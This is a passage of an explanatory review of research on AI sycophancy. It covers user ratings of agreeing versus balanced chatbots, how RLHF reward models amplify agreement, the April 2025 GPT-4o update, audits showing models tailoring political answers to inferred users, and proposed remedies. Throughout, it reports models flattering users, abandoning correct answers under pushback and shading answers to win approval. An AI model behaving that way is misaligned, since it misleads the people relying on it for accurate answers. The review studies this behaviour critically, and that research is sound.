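People preferred answers that took their side, but most did not strongly dislike the opposing ones, which scored close to neutral (0.47 and 0.48). Across all seven questions, 14% of readers of one-sided answers gave them an average of 0.25 or lower. About half of all readers of one-sided answers saw an argument against their own position. Even if all the low ratings came from this half, only about 28% of them disliked the opposing argument that much.

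An answer that gave both sides scored about 0.06, or 8%, lower than one that took the reader's side. The loss was much larger on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on whether to move police funding to social services. The two sides always got paragraphs of equal length, so Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to hearing from the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period," and said there was no other perspective to consider.

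Few people objected to balance so directly. Only 4% of readers gave a balanced answer an average rating of 0.25 or lower, and about a tenth of their comments complained of false balance, or about one reader in 250. Many more of these comments, 45%, complained that the answer was one-sided, which resembles the hostile media effect, though some readers may have meant that the answer gave weak arguments for their side. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the comments.

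Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether people favoured a carbon tax, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate was changing. We can therefore infer little from the high approval for balanced answers about how people rate factual verdicts, where giving both sides can leave a mistake uncorrected.

People may also mind an unwelcome fact less than an unwelcome opinion. In the 2016 crime experiment, including the FBI's figures lowered Trump supporters' ratings of the article's accuracy by only about 6% to 7% of the scale. In the study by Stray and colleagues, approval ratings were 27% of the scale lower for an answer against the reader's side than for one supporting it. The comparison is rough, because the article also reported Trump's own claims and the two studies measured different things, accuracy in the first and approval in the second.

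### A chatbot that puts accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate a chatbot that is more willing to contradict them. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. A mildly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one was told never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

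Naveed and Fain tested how well each version resisted pressure using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly pushed it toward a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions therefore changed how well the model resisted pressure but had little effect on its general knowledge.

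Next, 200 Americans each talked with one of the four versions about proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, people gave the accuracy-first chatbot 3.66 for treating their viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The differences from the baseline were all statistically significant.

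Naveed and Fain found that making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not significantly change users' ratings of respect or satisfaction. The strongly sycophantic version scored an estimated 0.03 points higher than the baseline for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction. Each version had only about 50 users, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The baseline was also very agreeable already. In three tests where a user first stated an opinion, it chose the matching answer between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, while a model unaffected by the user's opinion would average about 50%.

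*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They liked an ordinary chatbot about as much as one that validated their views. Approval may therefore level off once a chatbot is agreeable enough. If so, making an ordinary chatbot much more sycophantic would make it less accurate without making users like it more.

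Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results are not evidence that people preferred the less accurate chatbots because they were less accurate. The people who rated the chatbots were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, and they never saw the chatbots' answers to TruthfulQA. Someone who caught the strongly sycophantic version endorsing a claim she knew to be false might have trusted it less.

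People changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of discussions, with little difference between the accuracy-first chatbot and the other versions. But their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. People may find a chatbot less satisfying because it gives them reasons to doubt themselves, even when the doubt is useful.

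Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people write two emails and revise them using a chatbot's feedback. People who used the accuracy-first version added an average of 15 words, compared with 9 for the baseline. The final emails, graded by an AI, did not differ significantly in quality. On easy tasks like these, whether a chatbot flatters or criticizes the writer may make little difference to the result.

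### Agreement can make a chatbot look unbiased

If people rated a chatbot's neutrality by how evenly it treated the evidence, they would rate it as less neutral whether it took their side or opposed it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to affirm some participants' views and to question others'. For a third group, the model had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

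Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them. They saw the disagreeing chatbots as highly biased, which was reasonable, since the researchers had told those chatbots to challenge each participant's views, whatever they were. But participants mistakenly saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased, even though the researchers had told those to take the participant's side.

Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to one that disagreed made them less so. So even chatbots that people considered highly biased influenced them.

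In these experiments, supporters and opponents of gun control had different conversations, so they were not rating the same text. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people on both sides rated the same answers. On average, agreement with "This AI response is fair" was no more than 2% lower for a balanced answer, which gave both sides equal space, than for one arguing the reader's own side.

People therefore see a chatbot as neutral partly because it agrees with them. This may help explain why they disagree about which chatbots lean left or right, although company reputations matter too. It also means a chatbot could seem neutral to everyone by adapting its answers to each user.

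This does not show that people engaged in motivated reasoning, because anyone confident in her view has some reason to doubt a source that disagrees, as Ann did.

In the experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people tried three chatbots, and just over half picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that their choice gave the most objective advice, while those who picked the sycophantic one were more likely to say that it was the easiest to talk to. People may be able to recognize objectivity when they compare chatbots side by side, and still prefer something else. These conversations were about personal situations, though, where people may find it easier to admit that they could be wrong than they do in politics.

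### Advice about personal conflicts

People also dislike hearing that they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where most users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these approaches.

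On seven-point scales, participants rated the affirming replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher in quality than the critical ones. Those who received affirming replies were also 0.61 to 0.96 points more willing to return to the same adviser. Affirmation made them 1 to 2 points more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to apologize or try to repair the relationship.

Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they described the critical one that way about as often. In the political experiments, by contrast, people thought the disagreeing chatbots were biased. Perhaps people in a quarrel with a friend are more willing to believe that an outsider sees the matter more clearly than they do. In one of the experiments, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. An agreeable chatbot may therefore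 do the most harm when its users trust it to be impartial.

The same experiment varied whether the reply was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants rated the quality of a reply labelled as human 0.64 points higher and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more. But the label did not significantly affect whether they thought they themselves were in the right. Much of the research on fact-checks has also found that the source affects approval more than persuasion.

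Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with criticism, so their results could mean that people like agreement, dislike criticism, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* helps separate these explanations because it includes a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. The study began with 1,364 people. Those assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A control group used no chatbot.

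People felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral or critical one, and found its conversations more helpful. Over the three weeks, people in both the sycophantic and neutral groups felt increasingly understood, but the increase was steeper in the sycophantic group.

A shorter experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what people valued. In it, 391 people described a personal situation, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognizing people's strengths. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not significant.

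About 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not finish the three weeks, and this rate did not differ significantly between the three versions, even though approval was lower for some. But the researchers paid participants, with a bonus for completing every session, whereas an ordinary user who finds a chatbot unpleasant can switch to another one.

### Whether people dislike the disagreement or its manner

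People may object more to how a chatbot disagrees than to the disagreement itself. The accuracy-first chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had instructions to correct mistakes directly, skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws even when the user had not asked. It was also supposed to be respectful, but some people probably found it curt. It trailed the baseline by more on respect (0.78 points) than on trust (0.52 points), which fits this explanation. Naveed and Fain acknowledge they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement, the tone or both.

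Tone does not seem to explain why people prefer chatbots that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues wrote affirming and critical replies in two styles, either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Style did not significantly affect how people rated the replies' quality or whether they would return, though the effect of affirmation on trust in the adviser's integrity depended on style. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that tone had no bearing on the results (Fortune, 2026). In the three-week study, the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions about tone, and people still preferred the sycophantic one.

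Ratings of political answers are further evidence that content matters by itself. When Stray and colleagues showed people an argument for the conservative side, conservatives gave it 0.74 and liberals 0.48. Both groups read the same words, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap. Even if an argument never mentions the people who disagree with it, they may still find it ruder than people who agree with it do.

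A chatbot's manner includes validation as well as warmth, and the two can vary separately. A chatbot can cheerfully tell someone she is wrong, or tell her in a flat voice that her feelings make sense. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some agreeing chatbots offered facts that supported the participant's view, while others validated it without giving facts. The researchers varied the disagreeing chatbots in a similar way and found that validation was the main reason people enjoyed talking to agreeing chatbots, while one-sided facts were the main reason their attitudes became more extreme.

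This suggests that a chatbot could correct people without losing as much approval. It could tell the Trump voter that it is reasonable to worry about crime and that some neighbourhoods remain dangerous, if that is true, and then give her the FBI's figures. The comments that Stray and colleagues collected offer some support. Of the comments on balanced answers that readers rated highly, 88% praised a calm and respectful tone, 40% praised the answer for being impartial even where it disagreed with them, and only 10% mentioned that it agreed with them.

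However, in Rathje and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots that validated people also agreed with them. To test whether validation makes a correction more welcome, researchers would need to give people the same unwelcome verdict with and without validation, then measure both approval and belief change. They would also have to check that people understood the verdict, because validation can obscure it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took even a neutral reply as approval of what they had done. If the chatbot first told the Trump voter that her worry was reasonable, she might rate the answer highly and think it had confirmed that crime was out of control.

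## How user approval pushes training toward agreement

If the Trump voter gives a thumbs-down to a chatbot that tells her crime is falling, her rating may help shape the chatbot's next version. Developers train models on what people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This does not always produce a model that agrees with everyone, because the result depends largely on whose ratings the developers use and whether the model can distinguish between users.

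### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of following it with another one. Preference training comes next. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The model usually writes four to nine answers per prompt, according to Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

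Every ranking contains pairs in which a rater preferred one answer to another. Developers use these pairs to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two answers' rewards, and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with her to one that corrects her in 60% of comparisons. The formula fits these choices only if the agreeing answer's reward is 0.41 higher. The reward then favors agreement, even though nobody told the raters to look for it.

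Developers then tune the model to write answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealized version of this step, in which the model earns rewards but pays a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. In the best solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(*β*·*r*)

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose that before preference training, the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If *β* is 1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model now agrees 39% of the time. If *β* is 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times over, and the model agrees 76% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a strong tendency in the model.

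The same training has much less effect on a model that rarely agreed with the false belief beforehand. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the stronger training would raise this to 7%.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that weak and strong training can have opposite effects. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction in 60% of comparisons, but the tenth is so fawning that they prefer it in only 1%. The average reward for agreement is slightly lower than the reward for the correction, so very weak training would make the model a little less agreeable. With a *β* of 1, however, the model would agree 37% of the time instead of 30%, because it would drop the fawning answer and give the other nine more often. If raters punish blatant flattery, training may therefore produce a model that flatters more subtly.

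### When balance earns more than agreement

In politics, an answer that pleases one side usually displeases the other. The approval scores that Stray and colleagues collected show how this can work against sycophancy. If a developer used those scores as rewards, with equal numbers of conservative and liberal raters, an answer arguing for either side would earn an average of 0.61, while a balanced answer would earn 0.685. Training would therefore favour balance if the model had to give everyone the same answer.

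Balance would win even if the raters leaned fairly heavily to one side. Let *q* be the share of raters who are liberal. The liberal argument earns more than the balanced answer only if

0.75*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) > 0.69*q* + 0.68(1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be above 78%. By the same calculation, the conservative argument wins only if more than 78% of the raters are conservative.

If users rate the answers they receive and the model can identify which side each user is on, it can earn an average of 0.745 by giving conservatives the conservative argument and liberals the liberal one. A balanced answer earns less, so training again favors sycophancy.

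A model can gain from tailoring its answers even when it is unsure of the user's politics. An argument for the wrong side earns about 0.475, so a model that guesses correctly with probability *p* earns 0.745*p* + 0.475(1 − *p*) by tailoring every answer. This beats the balanced answer if *p* is above 78%. A model that tailored its answers only when it was confident, and otherwise stayed balanced, would gain something even if it couldn't tell what most users' politics were.

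This is only an illustration, because approval scores are not rewards. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between answers, and those choices do not record how strongly people feel. If every liberal slightly preferred the liberal argument to the balanced answer, and every conservative strongly preferred the balanced answer, each answer would win half the comparisons and the balanced one would lose its advantage. The issues were also about values, whereas on factual questions developers can reward accuracy directly.

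### Evidence that raters favour agreement

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that language models tended to repeat users' stated views back to them. Shapira and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that sycophancy often increases with model size and after preference training.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more realistic situations. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, for Meta's Llama 2. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the human ratings Anthropic had collected for training.

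Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers that scored well with the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

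Agreement is often the right response, though, and a rater may prefer it because they know the user is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate this reason from a preference for agreement itself. They used an AI judge to classify the claims in users' messages as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score how far each answer agreed with those claims.

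In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The answers were equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding these ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The figure was the same on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers from different models, but only 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

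The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But on invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter.

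That conclusion seems right about the raters, but even a weak preference can matter. In the earlier example, strong training turned a 60% preference for agreement into agreement three-quarters of the time, and 59% is almost the same. The effect depends largely on whether the reward model can detect when the user is right. If it can't, it may reward agreement in general, because answers that agreed with the user were usually the better ones in its training data.

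Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement had earned the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

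Raters might prefer a mistaken answer because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since the rater then always shares the user's beliefs. They have not tested this, but chatbot users do rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

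Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges that scored answers on qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had deliberately picked as likely to favour sycophancy. The model agreed when it should not have in about 3 percentage points more of its answers than after training with judges told to play down the same qualities. For qualities picked at random, this kind of agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

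### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

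OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

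A modest change in how much weight the reward gives to thumbs ratings can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal favours a correction by 0.3 and the thumbs ratings favour agreement by 0.4. If the thumbs ratings make up 40% of the total reward, the correction still gets a slightly higher reward, but if they make up 45%, agreement does.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

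OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the explanation does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The remedies it promised included giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, testing for sycophancy before releasing a model, and treating behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch. It also promised more personalization, which might satisfy people who want a blunter chatbot but could also make it easier for a chatbot to tailor its agreement to each user.

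As in Naveed and Fain's study, though, extra flattery does not always win more approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made decisions on tasks such as investing money or sharing it with someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. A version instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to do so. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

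The ordinary chatbot also narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no chatbot. It apparently gave them enough new information to outweigh its bias toward their existing views. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

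People's dislike of the extra flattery is hard to reconcile with the positive early reactions to the GPT-4o update. People may value flattery less when they have a specific decision to make, and many conversations with ChatGPT do not involve one.

### Whether current models tailor political answers

Timoneda's audit, published in September 2026, resembles ordinary use fairly closely. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. The users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking a question and then pressing twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers, and Timoneda counted a reply that took no position as a refusal.

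The systems behaved very differently on abortion. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers and shifted it toward the user's politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position for any user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in no more than 5% of its answers to anyone else. Grok 4.3 usually refused, but when it answered, its positions averaged about 4 for strong liberals and almost 0 for strong conservatives.

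The systems tailored their answers much less on climate change, where the evidence is strong. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all averaged at least 9.8, both for users who strongly accepted the consensus and for those who strongly doubted it. Gemma was accurate when it answered, but it often declined to take a position with sceptics. Grok averaged 8.35 for users who strongly accepted the consensus and 6.78 for those who strongly doubted it. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it took their side outright.

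Every system condemned Nazism, even to a sympathetic user, and every system tailored its opinion of pineapple on pizza to the user. So the firmness on climate change does not come from being unable to adapt. These results are fairly reassuring for someone asking about a well-established fact, except with Grok, but less so for someone asking about the many political claims that mix facts with values or rest on disputed evidence.

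Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found larger shifts with a blunter method. They gave six slightly older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans in a set of Pew surveys. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

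Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far toward the conservative as toward the progressive, measured by how closely their answers matched each party's. The difference is smaller if we count questions instead. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative and rose by 10 to 17 points for the progressive. The models also had less room to move left. On some questions, they had to predict which answer the person wanted to hear before giving their own. With no information about that person, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. A model's apparent opinion may therefore be partly a guess about what its audience wants to hear.

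More recent models also tailor their answers to the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on topics such as immigration and healthcare. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models, which anyone can download. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. No audit described here includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models released in November 2026.

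In these experiments, users announced their politics or openly discussed them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied what models pick up from everyday use. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would. The researchers then gave several models the conversations, or a short profile based on them, and asked the models for personal advice and explanations of political issues.

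With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice became 45% more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33%, while GPT-5.1's did not change significantly. Political explanations reflected the student's views more closely only when the model could infer them. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both figures are below the 78% in the reward example, although a "somewhat accurate" understanding is not the same as guessing the right side. Users who state their opinions are much easier to place, and Timoneda's systems could all put them in the right order from conservative to liberal.

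The audits show that models tailor their answers, but they don't show that preference training is the cause. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that models might also have learned from their original training text that people who write "illegal immigrants" tend to want different policies from people who write "undocumented migrants". To find the cause, researchers would need to test the same model before and after each stage of training.

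### Changing who rates the answers

The reward example suggests recruiting raters from both sides as a remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a representative group of raters, and the Community Alignment dataset offers some support because it shows almost no preference for agreement. But it also used different prompts and instructions from the other datasets, so the raters may not be the reason.

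Even with raters from both political sides, a reward model can learn to favor agreement with the user if each person rates only the answers to her own questions. Conservatives and liberals will each reward answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues note that this can happen even when the training data covers both sides of every issue equally.

Having people on both sides rate every answer would help. Suppose a liberal asks about abortion and the model gives her the liberal argument. She and others on her side rate it 0.75, but conservatives rate it 0.47, so its average falls to 0.61, below that of a balanced answer. Tailoring the answer to her politics then doesn't raise the model's score. This works only when the two sides disagree, because if they share a false belief, both may reward the answer that confirms it.

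X uses a related method for its user-written Community Notes. Its algorithm predicts each rating with a formula of the form

rating = *m* + *u* + *n* + *f*·*g*

where *m* is the average rating, *u* is how generous the rater is, and *n* is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term is the part of the rating that comes from a shared viewpoint. The algorithm infers the rater's position *f* and the note's position *g* from patterns in who likes what. If only one side likes a note, *f*·*g* accounts for its high ratings and *n* stays low. X generally shows a note only if *n* is high enough.

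Separating out viewpoint has an advantage over a simple average when one side has more raters. If 80% of the raters in the reward example were liberal, the liberal argument would average 0.694 and the balanced answer 0.688, so the liberal argument would win. An algorithm that perfectly separated out viewpoint would still score the liberal argument 0.61 and the balanced answer 0.685, so the balanced answer would win.

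However, a method that rewards cross-party approval can fail when one party rejects a fact. A note that says Biden won the 2020 election might get a low score because many Republicans dislike it. Stray and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy opponents could encourage accuracy, since each side has a reason to object to the other's false claims, but they have not tested this. They also measured approval of ready-made answers and did not train a model on the ratings. In Hegemann's study, the notes' advantage over professional labels was not robust.

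### Hiding the user's politics

A model that doesn't know the user's politics cannot tailor its answers to them. Jain and colleagues found that political mirroring increased only when the model could infer the user's views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A developer could therefore withhold such profiles from the model when a user asks it to check a political claim, but still provide them for other tasks, such as recommending recipes.

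This would not hide opinions that people reveal in the question itself. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same policy questions in terms favoured by one side or the other. Changing the terms switched the side the model supported in 16.9% of cases for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three other models. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%.

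Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that a user's political identity and her stated opinion influence models separately. Across 13 models, those that moved most toward a user's stated opinion were not necessarily those that moved most toward the opinion they associated with her political group. Removing a label such as "conservative" may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy in a model that responds mainly to stated opinions.

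A developer could have a second model rewrite the question in neutral terms before the chatbot answers it. If the Trump voter asked "Why is the media lying about the crime wave in Washington?", the chatbot would receive "Has crime in Washington risen or fallen?" But she might reasonably feel that the answer left out part of her question.

### Paying for accuracy

Developers can also change what earns a reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The corrected reward is

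*r* − *λ*·*A*

where *A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is whatever cancels the advantage of agreement. In the first example, with a reward gap of 0.41, the penalty would be 0.41. The model would then agree with the false belief 30% of the time, as it did before preference training. A larger penalty would be needed to bring it below that.

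The proof is theoretical, but Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, because a model could learn to avoid saying "you're right" and instead leave out the facts that count against the user. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty would train the model to contradict people who are correct.

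Sharma and colleagues gave the Claude 2 reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, then used its scores to choose between answers. The chosen answers were more truthful than those selected using its scores without that request. The reward model could evidently identify many of the better answers, but normally scored them too low.

For some tasks, developers can reward a model without relying on people's opinions. A program can test whether computer code runs correctly and reward the model only if it does. Political fact-checks are harder to grade, but a developer could use claims that official records clearly settle, such as claims about the FBI's crime figures, and reward the model for the right verdict regardless of who asked. The developer would have to choose carefully, since professional fact-checkers agreed with one another on only about 60%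 of the posts they checked on X. Even if the model learned to judge clear claims accurately, it might still flatter people about unclear ones.

Users may approve somewhat less of a chatbot that puts accuracy first, as they did of the one Naveed and Fain tested. A company that rewards accuracy in training but chooses which model to release by asking users what they like could therefore undo the gains in accuracy.

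### Neutrality rules and tests

Governments have also begun to influence how models answer political questions. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" requires government contractors to supply AI that is "ideologically neutral". Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded by tuning their models to do well on tests of neutrality, many of which the companies designed themselves.

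OpenAI's test grades a model's answers for bias on about 500 prompts, with five differently slanted questions on each of 100 topics. Anthropic's test of even-handedness compares the model's answers to pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Timoneda notes that both use single questions instead of longer conversations, and vary the slant of the prompt but not what the model knows about the user. Neither company explains in its public statements on political neutrality how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred.

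These tests could catch a model that favours one party, and OpenAI's might catch one that follows the slant of a question. They are less suited to catching a model that learns a user's politics from her earlier conversations. A model that flattered conservatives and liberals equally could seem even-handed.

Average scores can hide whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. On Timoneda's abortion scale, a model that refuses to answer and is scored as a neutral 5 has the same average as one that answers 0 to half its users and 10 to the other half. When Grok 4.3 replaced Grok 3, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, counting refusals as 5. But Grok 3 had tailored its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda could make this comparison only because the audit's scripts had already been run on Grok 3 in February 2026, before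 the model became unavailable.
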